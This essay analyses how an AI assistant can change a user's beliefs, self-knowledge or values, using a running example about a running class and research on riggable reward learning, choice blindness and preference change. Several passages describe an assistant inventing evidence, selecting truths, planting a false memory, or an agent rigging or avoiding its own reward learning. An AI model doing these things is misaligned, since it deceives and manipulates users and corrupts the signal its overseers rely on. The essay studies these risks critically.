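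Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters ought to believe. They define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best possible system after training, and concede that forming them "may require oracle knowledge". They tested this with a simulated agent that crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes took a random step. Simulated raters judged the agent's routes based on how often they assumed it took random steps. The rater with the accurate assumption produced the best-trained agent at three of the four rates tested. But when the true rate was 10%, a rater who assumed the agent never took random steps did better, with an average score of 3.11 against 1.47. The beliefs that make feedback most useful are therefore usually close to the true ones, but can differ from them.

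### True information, a lie and a selection of truths

A change in belief counts as belief change whether or not the new belief is true. Suppose the true probability that the class improves fitness is 0.6. The assistant shows Ana a good trial, p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and she rates the class at 7, which is what it is worth by her own values.

Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.2, so she was right all along, and the assistant invents a trial that again raises p to 0.6. She now rates the class at 7, although it is worth 3 by her own values, and each week she goes, she gives up a film worth 5.

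The assistant can achieve the same without saying anything false. Suppose fifty people have taken the class and ten of them got fitter. The assistant describes six who got fitter and four who didn't, and Ana, who assumes that they are typical, concludes that p is 0.6. A random draw of ten people would include six or more who got fitter about once in 500 draws.

Each of these is a belief change, because b changed and v did not. The definition doesn't separate a lie from good evidence, which some might consider the important difference, but it does let us say that the lie left Ana 2 points a week worse off. We can say this only because her values stayed the same. If the assistant had raised w to 30 instead, she would have lost nothing by her new values.

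We have to compare her new belief with the facts to tell the good trial from the lie. To catch the selection of truths, we also have to look at how the assistant chose its evidence, because a rule against false statements alone would allow such selection. Dandekar and colleagues propose a rule for the similar problem of informing raters about an AI system. Under their rule, showing raters a representative sample of the system's behaviour is truthful calibration, and picking examples to steer their ratings is manipulation.

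### Evaluation under correct beliefs

The earlier proposal, to score actions as the person would if their beliefs were correct, can be written as a formula:

U*(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

The score now uses the true probability P instead of the person's belief b, and v is unchanged. Ana's p no longer appears in the score, so raising it affects the score only if it changes what she does. If the true probability is 0.2, talking her into the class lowers the score from 5 to 3. If it is 0.6, informing her raises the score from 5 to 7.

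Marklund and Van Roy's method of separating goals from beliefs fits this objective well. The learner keeps the reward function r, discards the number V that holds the person's expectations, and lets the system plan with its own model of the world. They contrast it with an earlier method that judges each action by how much it falls short of the best one and assumes that the person knows which action is best. Suppose again that a person wrongly believes a robot can leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. If the goal is on the right, they may approve when the robot moves left. Under the earlier method, a learner that knows the real layout infers that they want the robot to be on the left, mistaking a false belief about the grid for a goal.

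However, the objective depends only on the results of a person's beliefs, not on how the person came to hold them. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and Ana distrusts trials but believes anecdotes. An invented anecdote that gets her to the class earns the same 7 as an honest report would. A designer who thinks it wrong to deceive her, even for her own benefit, has to add a separate rule against it.

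The earlier objection also applies here, since someone has to decide which beliefs are correct. In practice the assistant would use its own estimate of P instead of Ana's. If it wrongly estimates 0.6 while she rightly believes 0.2, it will steer her from the film to the class and record a gain of 2 when she has lost 2.

Many decisions can be made without an exact probability, which weakens the objection. The class is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.4, so an expert who says 0.5 and another who says 0.9 can agree on what Ana should do. But if one says 0.3 and the other 0.5, somebody has to choose between their estimates.

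A designer could avoid appointing a judge of the truth by requiring only that the assistant show Ana representative evidence and let her draw the conclusion. Somebody would still have to decide what the evidence should represent. Suppose fifteen of the fifty people came every week, and nine of those fifteen got fitter. The success rate is 0.2 among everyone who joined and 0.6 among those who came every week. Both figures are true, and which one applies to Ana depends on whether she would come every week, which is a fact about her rather than the class.

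## Self-knowledge: finding out what one already wanted

Whether Ana would come every week is one of many things about herself that she may not know. Another is how much she would enjoy running in a group. Suppose there are two accounts of her. On the first, she loves running with other people and would get 5 points of enjoyment from every class. On the second, she would get none. If q is the probability she gives to the first account, her rating becomes

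rating = w × p + 5 × q

At q = 0.2 she expects 1 point of enjoyment, so she rates the class at 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3. If the assistant asks about the sports she played at school and she becomes sure of the first account, q rises to 1 and her rating to 7. Someone with several accounts of themselves averages over all of them:

U(a) = Σₖ q(k) × Σₒ b(o | a) × vₖ(o)

Here k runs over the accounts, and vₖ(o) is how much the person values outcome o if account k is true.

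Self-knowledge is a change in q that moves probability towards the account that was already true, while v and b stay the same. The same conversation could also mislead Ana. If she would get nothing from running with others, the class is worth only 2 to her, but she will rate it at 7 and give up a film worth 5 to go. Her new rating is the same whether she has learned the truth or been misled, so we cannot tell from the rating which happened.

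### Whether this is only belief change about oneself

We could add "Ana loves running in a group" to the list of facts about the world and make q part of b. This works well for enjoyment, because Ana always valued pleasant evenings and was unsure whether the class would give her one, much as she was unsure whether it would make her fitter. It works less well for w. Suppose she realises that she never cared much about fitness and had only repeated what her parents used to say. She has then learned how much weight fitness has in her own values, which no fact about running classes could have taught her.

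A practical reason to keep q separate, even for enjoyment, is that an assistant can change what the belief is about. Showing Ana a trial does not change how well running classes work. Asking for her best memories of school sport may improve her estimate of how much she enjoys group running, but it may also make her enjoy it more by attaching good memories to it. Her belief that she would love the class would then be false before the conversation and true after it. An accurate belief about the world is usually good evidence that the person learned something, but a belief about oneself can be accurate because the assistant made it so.

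The evidence for p and q also differs. A researcher can check p by following fifty people who took the class, but to check q, the researcher mostly has to ask Ana, whose belief is in question. The researcher can also get some indirect evidence from her friends and past habits.

She can also find out for herself by trying a class. Suppose one class is enough. At q = 0.2, she gives up 2 points on average by trying it, because she expects 3 from the class and 5 from the film. Afterwards, there is a 0.2 chance that she has found something worth 7 a week instead of 5, so she gains 0.4 a week on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile if she will be choosing between the two for more than five further weeks. An assistant that books only what she currently rates highest would never book the trial.

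### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model an assistant for someone in Ana's position. A multi-armed bandit is a choice among slot machines, or arms, whose average payouts the player can learn only by playing. Chan and colleagues put a robot between the player and the machines. In each round the person requests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot sees the requests but never the payouts. The two of them try to keep regret low, which is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm every time:

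regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm the robot pulled in round t. The payouts stand for how much the person likes each arm, and the robot cannot change them. It can only affect what the person finds out, so every change in the person's requests comes from learning or from chance.

Someone who already knows what they want is easy to help, even if they make mistakes. If they request the best arm more often than any other, the assistant can pull whichever arm they have requested most, and its expected regret stays finite however long they play. But this rule can fail when the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues consider a choice between an arm of known value and an arm of unknown value, like Ana's choice between the film and the class. Suppose she always requests whichever has been better so far, and her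 first class is bad. She goes back to films, the assistant sees a steady preference for films and books them, and neither finds out that she would have loved the second class. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some cases of this kind, the average regret per round never shrinks to zero.

The robot can avoid this by making the person try things. Suppose the person requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot can then set aside some rounds to try every arm, making these rounds rarer over time but never stopping them, and in all other rounds pull the arm the person has requested most. The average regret then goes to zero.

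A person who does well alone is not always easier to help. Suppose each pull pays either 1 or 0, and someone repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. Alone, they never settle on the best arm, so their regret grows in proportion to the time they play. But the robot can work out from each request whether the previous pull paid, so it knows as much as if it had seen the payouts. Chan and colleagues prove that it can then do as well as the best possible player. In general, for the robot to keep its probability of choosing the wrong one of N arms to at most f, the person's requests must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

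They tested this on simulated people playing a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each way of learning, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the payouts and made only occasional mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows |
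|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising and little-tried arms, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal play (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal player had the lowest regret alone, 3.2, but its regret rose to about 3.9 with help because the robots were imperfectly trained. The player who repeats its choice after a win had a regret of 3.5 with help. Across twelve variants of these strategies, regret with help was lower when the first five requests carried more information about the best arm (r = −0.82).

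Assuming that people already know what they want left four of the five learners worse off. It also distorted inference about the payouts. When Chan and colleagues estimated them from five choices under this assumption, the estimates for three of the five strategies were worse than having no data. A wrong model of how people learn can also do harm, though the robot trained for the first strategy in the table helped every learner except the near-optimal one.

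Nobody has shown that real people learn in any of these ways. Real likings, unlike the payouts of the arms, may also change as people try things. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes the mere exposure effect, a tendency to prefer things simply because one has encountered them, as robust across many domains. An assistant that sends Ana to ten classes to help her find out whether she likes them may therefore make her like them more.

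### When only the assistant has something to discover

In many recent tests of AI assistants, the simulated user already knows all their own preferences. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a set of preferences, hidden from the assistant, about how it should answer. For example, a patient asking about symptoms might want reassurance and little jargon. The user answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and the assistant has up to five turns to discover the preferences. The 21 models tested asked 1.42 questions on average, and in 29.0% of cases their personalised answers matched the user's preferences less well than a generic answer did.

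In the terms used here, the user's q in this test is certain and correct, and only the assistant's beliefs change. Questions cannot influence the user's preferences, so the only drawback of asking more questions is the time it takes. With a real patient who has never thought about how much detail they want, the question itself may shape the answer.

*ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, comes closer to self-knowledge because it includes "triggered" preferences, which the user forms only after the assistant brings something up. A shopper looking for running shoes may learn from the assistant that some have carbon-fibre plates, and only then want them. Asking beforehand would not reveal this preference. In the shopping tests, five models from 2025 or earlier scored between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1 on triggered preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on firm preferences that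 the user had not mentioned. In the travel tests, the models scored higher on triggered preferences, which were about as hard for most of them as requests that no available option could meet.

The simulated shopper's instructions contain the triggered preference from the start, with a note to reveal it only if the assistant mentions the feature. A real shopper who asks for carbon-fibre plates may have learned a fact about shoes, recognised a wish for speed they had never put into words, or started to want what the assistant praised. The scoring counts all three as success.

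### Whether the answer was settled in advance

If Ana discovered that she loves group running, this must have been true of her before the assistant asked. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn a similar idea into a precise condition. They study an AI agent that learns its own reward function while acting on it, so applying their condition to a person is an extension of their work. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if what the agent ends up wanting depends only on facts about its environment:

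P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent did and saw, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals an answer that already existed. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. Even if asking the mother reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions,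 the child would still ask her, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 for medicine.

Suppose the assistant could ask Ana about either her school relay team or a gym membership she abandoned. If the first conversation would lead her to conclude that she loves group running and the second that she hates it, the assistant's choice of topic decided the answer. If she would reach the same conclusion after both, or reach it after one and remain unsure after the other, the result is consistent with discovery. An assistant can therefore pass the test without being passive. For example, booking a trial class affects how much Ana learns about herself, but it need not affect which answer she reaches.

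We cannot have both conversations with the same Ana, but we can compare groups. Suppose a hundred people each give a probability of 0.2 to loving group running, and they are right on average, so about twenty of them love it. If eighty leave the conversation sure that they have always loved it, about sixty of those eighty are wrong or have changed. People may systematically misjudge themselves, in which case the comparison is weaker evidence.

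This comparison tests a weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggability: the agent's actions must leave the average outcome of learning unchanged. Their chess example shows how much this condition can allow. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, however, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward function. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, but the agent is now always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. An assistant could likewise convince everyone who loves group running that they hate it, and an equal number who hate it that they love it. The group total would stay the same, but forty of the hundred people would be wrong about whether they like group running.

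An agent with a riggable learning process may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would recommend medicine, and the agent in effect knows it. If it asks neither of them, it keeps giving equal weight to both careers, so it goes straight for the banker's money and credits itself with a reward of 4.9. Under the reward function it would have learned by asking, its reward is −0.1. An assistant rewarded according to Ana's own expectations could have a similar reason to keep her from trying a class that would disappoint her.

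Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward function as whatever the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but would gain nothing by doing so. For Ana, the corresponding standard would be what she would have concluded without the assistant. This removes the assistant's influence, but also discards anything she could have found out only with its help. If nobody had asked about her school days, q would have stayed at 0.2.

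### Experiences that change the person who has them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that people cannot try out first and that imagination does not help them make. She argues that someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for them, and that having one may also change what they care about most. The first problem concerns q, since the person cannot learn the relevant facts about themselves in advance, and the second concerns v.

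Suppose a woman rates life without children at 5 and expects life with a child to be worth 3. She has a child, and a year later she rates her new life at 9 and the old one at 2. She says that she had always wanted this without knowing it. But what someone would come to value is different from what they value now. It was already true before the birth that she would rate parenthood at 9 if she became a parent, but this doesn't show that she already wanted it. It was also already true of Bob that he would rate conspiracy content at 100 if the system showed it to him.

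Ana's enjoyment of the class also appears only if she goes. But she valued pleasant evenings before she went, so the discovery counts by standards she already had. The new mother makes the same kind of discovery if she enjoys quiet mornings with her child more than she expected. If she now puts the child's welfare above the career she used to care about most, she may have new standards, in which case her earlier self was not mistaken about what she valued then. Most parents probably experience both, so "I had always wanted this" can be partly true.

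An assistant could try to predict her satisfaction from that of similar people who had children. This is reasonable, but Paul objects that someone who decides this way has set aside their own point of view on their life. The satisfied parents in the data also rate parenthood by the values they have as parents. The assistant therefore cannot tell from a high average whether they discovered what they already wanted or came to want parenthood after having children.

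### Choices that reveal and choices that change

Psychologists have studied a smaller version of this question since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice paradigm. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then evaluate the whole set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call the total movement the spread, and for fifty years they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like. The usual explanation was that people adjust their attitudes to ease their discomfort about the good points of what they gave up.

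In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two items they had rated equally, and then between the rejected item and a third with the same rating. Only 37% chose the item they had rejected before, compared with 53% of children who had made no first choice. The experimenters concluded that rejecting something makes children like it less. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that people whose preferences never change can produce the same result.

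But equal ratings are rough, and each child probably had a slight order of preference. A child who picks the apple over the banana probably likes it better, which leaves three of the six possible orders, apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The banana comes before the cherry in only one of these, so children with fixed preferences should choose the banana over the cherry about a third of the time, which is close to 37%.

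The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose someone's true liking for one poster is 6 and for another is 4, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and she happens to rate both at 5. She will probably choose the first poster, and her next ratings will be 6 and 4 on average. The chosen poster's rating will then have risen by 1 and the rejected one's fallen by 1, although her true liking for each is unchanged. A system that fitted a new θ after each round of ratings would record a preference change caused by the choice.

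To measure this effect, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, whose choice came too late to cause it. The difference was not significant. In a second study, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose, and the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94. This difference was borderline (p = 0.06), but it suggests that a choice with real consequences might have an effect of its own.

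Chen and Risen also offer a proof that fixed preferences always produce a positive spread. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, shows that the proof is wrong in general by giving a model that meets all its assumptions but can produce a negative spread. The result holds when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge that the old experiments are still flawed, because a method for detecting preference change should not detect it in people whose preferences are fixed. Chen and Risen also found the false spread in their own experiments, which do not depend on the proof.

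Later experiments that controlled for the problem found a smaller effect. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four such studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40, with no sign that unpublished null results explained it.

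Sharot and colleagues (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked people to choose between holiday destinations that had supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen had actually shown strings of nonsense letters. People's ratings rose for the destinations they believed they had picked, but not for those a computer picked for them. Their choices could not have reflected what they already liked, so the rise cannot be self-knowledge. Either they came to like the destinations more, or they formed a false belief that they had liked them all along.

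Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe how such a false belief could arise. A shopper remembers buying a certain shampoo, infers that she must like it, and buys it again, having forgotten that she was in a hurry the first time. They tested for the effect using choices with real money. First, 840 people chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly assigned to be clearly better or clearly worse. Later, they chose between the target and a third lottery with different advantages. People picked the target about equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. They could see each lottery's odds and prizes, so they may have had less need to guess what they liked than people choosing between holidays or paintings.

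### Reasons for choices that nobody made

If asking Ana is the main way to check q, it matters whether people report accurately on why they want things. In choice-blindness experiments, people choose between two options and the experimenter secretly gives them the one they rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes the original version, in which people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenters presented the face they had rejected. Most of the time, people did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The experimenters found no significant difference between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

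*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta et al., 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains, and that people even come to prefer the option they had rejected. An explanation invented on the spot can therefore change what someone says they like.

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on Ana and tells her, wrongly, that she once described how much she loved her school relay team. She may accept this, explain what she loved about it, and rate the class at 7. She would be sincere, and neither the assistant nor an outside observer could tell from her explanation that the memory was false. The experiments concern quick choices with little at stake, such as which of two strangers is more attractive, and people may be harder to mislead about things they have thought about for years. But many of the preferences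 an assistant asks about, such as which shoes or films someone wants, are closer to these quick choices.

### Whether preferences are discovered or constructed

Some psychologists would say that Ana had no settled liking to discover. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind. In his best-known evidence, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. If they already had a definite preference, either the choice or the price did not reflect it, and it is hard to say which.

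The answer depends on whether the experimenter asks for a choice or a price, just as the child's career depends on which parent the child asks. We can use this kind of dependence to judge how far to speak of discovery in a given case. If different fair ways of asking lead a person to the same answer, something about the person probably fixed it; otherwise, the method of asking supplied at least part of it. By this standard, Ana's enjoyment of group running looks like something she can discover, because she can go to several classes and see whether the pleasure recurs. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that economists who follow Charles Plott take a similar view of consumer tastes, holding that people do not know their true tastes at first and discover them, incompletely, through experience.

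An opposing view on AI alignment forums goes further and applies this to values in general. It separates a person's values from their current estimate of those values, and holds that most apparent changes are changes in the estimate. On this view, someone who seems to have stopped valuing something has usually realised that they never valued it. Supporters point out that these estimates change with evidence, much as beliefs do. They accept that underlying values sometimes change, and that asking people is a poor way to find out how often, because most people don't keep track of whether their values or their estimates changed.

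Many ordinary cases fit the view that these changes are typically discoveries. A student who leaves law school after a year of boredom has probably learned something about herself rather than lost an interest in law. But there is little evidence that discovery is the more common kind of change. People say "I realised that I never wanted it" after a discovery, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that they might also say it after an outside influence. Anyone who assumes that the typical case is discovery will mistake some of these influences for discoveries, and an assistant could use the same assumption to pass off changes that it caused as discoveries.

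The dispute also affects how a designer should treat Ana's two ratings. In a DR-MDP with a single θ, her move from 3 to 7 makes her case normatively ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears if she discovered that she loves group running, because the class was then worth 7 to her by the only values she ever had. If she constructed her answer during the conversation, the ambiguity remains, but she may well have constructed the earlier 3 in the same way when somebody first asked her to rate the class. The fact that the 3 came first is then a weak reason to treat it as what she really wanted.

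## Value change: what is left when beliefs are held fixed

Some people give up bacon because they believe it is bad for them. They miss it at first, but over time they lose the taste for it. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) uses them as an example of tastes that shift without any new belief. If a doctor convinced one of these people in the first month that bacon was harmless, they would probably go back to it. After two years they might not, because the change in taste would no longer depend on the belief that started it.

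To test for value change, we can restore a person's earlier beliefs about the world and about themselves, keep their current values, and see whether they would still choose differently than before. If they would, their values have changed. Ana now rates the class at 7. If the assistant tripled her concern for fitness, restoring p = 0.2 and e = 1 gives 30 × 0.2 + 1 = 7, and she still prefers the class. If it changed only her beliefs about running classes or about herself, her rating returns to 3 and she goes back to the film. *Supposition and Choice* makes the same distinction in terms from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. A change in an option's expected value is doxastic if it comes from the person's probabilities and valuational if it comes from their measure of value.

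The test recalculates a person's preferences using their old beliefs, but it does not undo what has happened to them. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) describes an outgoing person who stops liking social events after a letter tells them that someone they loved has died. Information caused this change, but the person's liking for parties had not depended on believing that the loved one was alive, so restoring that belief would not make parties appealing again. Strohmaier and Messerli call the change fundamental because the lost preference did not rest on any other preference or belief.

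One choice may not be enough to detect a value change. If w rose from 10 to 15 and p from 0.2 to 0.4, Ana would also rate the class at 15 × 0.4 + 1 = 7. With p put back to 0.2, she rates it at 4, still below the film, so her choice between the two would not reveal that she cares more about fitness. A choice between the class and a walk worth 3.5 would reveal it, because with p at 0.2 she would take the walk under her old values and the class under her new ones. We therefore have to consider every choice she might face. The test also can't fully divide the 4-point rise between the two causes. The new belief alone would add 2 points and the new values alone would add 1. The last point appears only when both change, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

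The test also assumes that values can affect choices directly. If Ana acted only on what she thought she valued, restoring her earlier beliefs about herself would undo every change in her choices, and nothing would count as a value change. The assumption is plausible for some desires, since a smoker can reach for a cigarette without first judging how much they want one. For larger commitments, such as a career, choices may depend mostly on what people think they value.

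### Whether tastes ever have to change

Two economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that we never need to say that someone's tastes have changed. Their argument has five steps:

1. People do not want the things they buy for their own sake. They want what they make from them with their own time and skill, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A concert ticket is a market good, and the appreciation of music is a commodity.
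2. How much people want each commodity is stable over time and similar from person to person.
3. Experience builds up skills for producing commodities. Stigler and Becker call these skills consumption capital.
4. What a commodity costs someone is the time and money they need to produce one more unit of it, which is its shadow price. Consumption capital can change this price even if nothing in the shops does.
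5. When a person starts to behave differently, economists can therefore look for a change in shadow prices or income instead of a change in tastes.

The second step is the bold one, and Stigler and Becker say that nobody can prove it directly. They defend it by its results, arguing that an economist who attributes a change to tastes stops looking for causes, while one who assumes fixed tastes keeps looking.

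Their main example answers Alfred Marshall, who had written that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker keep the taste fixed and let the skill grow. The appreciation that someone gets from an evening depends on the time they spend and on their music capital, which in turn depends on their education and on all the music they have appreciated before. The shadow price of a unit of appreciation is then

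price = (value of an hour) / (appreciation gained from one more hour) − (value of time saved later)

As the listener becomes more skilled, an hour yields more appreciation, so the price falls and they consume more. The last term is there because listening today also makes future listening more productive.

Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 1 to a listener, and her alternative is a film worth 5. Her first concert gives her 3 units, and each concert teaches her enough to get half a unit more from the next. The fifth concert is as good as the film, and the sixth, at 5.5, is better. She now prefers concerts to films, though she values appreciation exactly as she did before. The first four concerts are worth 5 less in total than four films, and she doesn't make up the loss until the ninth, so starting is worthwhile only if she has more than nine evenings ahead of her. Stigler and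 Becker use the same reasoning to explain why the young take up new customs more readily than the old. Old people have fewer years left to benefit from new skills, so they can behave differently from the young even if both have the same tastes.

In Stigler and Becker's model of heroin use, the commodity is euphoria, and each use lowers the user's stock of "euphoric capital", so later euphoria costs more. If demand for euphoria falls only a little as its cost rises, people take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. They conclude that the insensitivity to price causes the addiction, not the reverse. They also accept that someone who foresaw this and used heroin anyway would be worse off if others prevented them.

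The test finds no change in values, as Stigler and Becker would want. If we put back the listener's old belief that a concert gives her 3 units, she returns to the film. Her belief about concerts changed because she herself changed, much as someone stops wanting a walk when it starts to rain. She was not mistaken before her first concert, and she did not discover a liking she already had. It is therefore best to count consumption capital among the facts that world beliefs are about, and to treat the person's own skills as part of the world.

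It is harder to say what happens when the assistant praises athletic people until Ana's w triples. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of belief, so a household buys more of an advertised product because it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the product yields more of a commodity it always wanted. On their approach, Ana always wanted to be admired and now expects fitness to bring more admiration, so w was never a fundamental value. We could test this by convincing her that nobody admires runners. If her concern for fitness then fell back to 10, that would support the explanation. If it did not, a defender of fixed tastes would have to propose another hidden commodity, perhaps self-respect, and could always propose a further one if that failed too.

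### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

Strohmaier and Messerli object to positing hidden commodities in this way. To explain heroin use with fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker must assume a commodity, euphoria, and a particular demand for it. To explain changing fashions, they must assume a wish for social distinction, which clothes satisfy only while they are new. Richard Bradley argues that such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. A model with fixed tastes is also less general, because it is the special case of changing tastes in which the change is zero. The remaining argument for fixed tastes is simplicity, and each added commodity weakens it.

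Strohmaier and Messerli add a causal argument. Heroin alters the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin left all the fundamental ones unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to change preferences in the same way. This will not persuade an economist who thinks "preference" only summarizes what people choose. But a designer who wants a system to respect what someone cares about has to assume that preferences are more than such a summary, and so has reason to side with Strohmaier and Messerli.

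Another way to keep tastes fixed is to describe outcomes in ever finer detail, until each change in taste looks like a response to news about one of the details. The decision theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose criticism Strohmaier and Messerli adopt, reply that this would require people to have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of things. The changes would also have to obey the rules for learning from evidence, under which nobody can expect in advance that evidence will move them in a particular direction. If Ana were certain that tomorrow's conversation would raise her p to 0.6, then p should be 0.6 today. Yet people often foresee changes in what they want. Someone who tries heroin may not crave it now but know that they will in a month.

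Consumption capital avoids this difficulty because skills can grow or decay on a predictable schedule. Stigler and Becker therefore have a stronger position than anyone who claims that all preference change is learning, but choices alone may not confirm their account. The listener who now rates concerts at 5.5 would make the same choices if a concert still gave her 3 units and each unit had become worth 1.83.

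### Bradley's three models

Bradley replies to the thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) with three models that differ in what they hold fixed. In classical conditioning, people's preferences change only because they receive information, and everything else about them stays the same. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in their prior beliefs, the beliefs they bring to the information. Generalised conditioning allows changes in their fundamental desires as well.

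| Model | What can change | How it could account for Ana's rating of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She reads about a good trial, and p rises to 0.6 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | With no new evidence, she drops her assumption that exercise never works for people like her, and p rises to 0.6 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Either of these, or w rises to 30 |

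If tastes are fixed, one of the first two models should be enough for every case. Only generalised conditioning can describe a change that passes the test. Strohmaier and Messerli give its rule for the new rating of an option β:

W(β) = Σᵢ [V(β | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] × Q(αᵢ | β)

The αᵢ are cases that together cover every possibility, such as Ana getting fitter and Ana not getting fitter. W(αᵢ) is what each case is worth by her new values, and Q(αᵢ | β) is its new probability if she takes option β. V(β | αᵢ) is what the option adds in that case by her old ratings. The class adds 1 whether or not she gets fitter, and getting fitter is now worth 30, so the class is worth (1 + 30) × 0.2 + (1 + 0) × 0.8 = 7. Because V(β | αᵢ) stays the same, a change in how much she cares about fitness changes how much she values everything that affects fitness but leaves her other preferences unchanged.

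Bradley's framework also allows a precise statement of what someone who denies fundamental change is committed to. If ω and ω′ are two completely specified ways the world could be, v is the person's old measure of desirability and v* the new one, then

v*(ω) ≥ v*(ω′) if and only if v(ω) ≥ v(ω′)

In other words, the person never changes the order in which they rank complete outcomes. Such a ranking can miss a large change in values. When w triples, Ana still ranks a class that works above the film, and the film above a class that fails, but she now takes a gamble that she used to refuse. Her order changes only if we add an outcome worth between 11 and 31, such as a weekend away worth 20. A modeller who checks for value change by asking people to rank guaranteed outcomes should therefore include many of them.

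Generalised conditioning describes how a change in one value affects the others, but not why the change happened. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both experience a patient's death, which teaches them nothing new about medicine. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Nothing in their values, beliefs or experience up to then distinguishes them, so Strohmaier and Messerli add a quantity called commitment, which measures how intense an experience has to be to overturn a preference. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, likewise objects that Bradley's approach is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, which is a reason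 not to expect a mechanical rule for when it occurs. But the lack of such a rule is a serious gap for someone who wants to predict what an AI system will do to people.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, attributes this to a blind drive that the fox is unaware of, which brings his desires into line with what he can get. The fox did not train himself to want less, as a Buddhist might. Elster saw this as a problem for judging policies by whether they satisfy people's desires, because if desires adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them.

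The fable leaves open what changed. Suppose the fox first thought the grapes had a 0.8 chance of being sweet, and that sweet grapes were worth 10 to him and sour ones nothing. He rated them at 8, but after failing to reach them he rates them at 2. He may now think they have only a 0.2 chance of being sweet, which would be a belief change even though he had no evidence for it. Or he may still think they have a 0.8 chance of being sweet, but value sweet grapes at only 2.5. He could also be pretending. We can't tell which of these happened from his rating of this one bunch.

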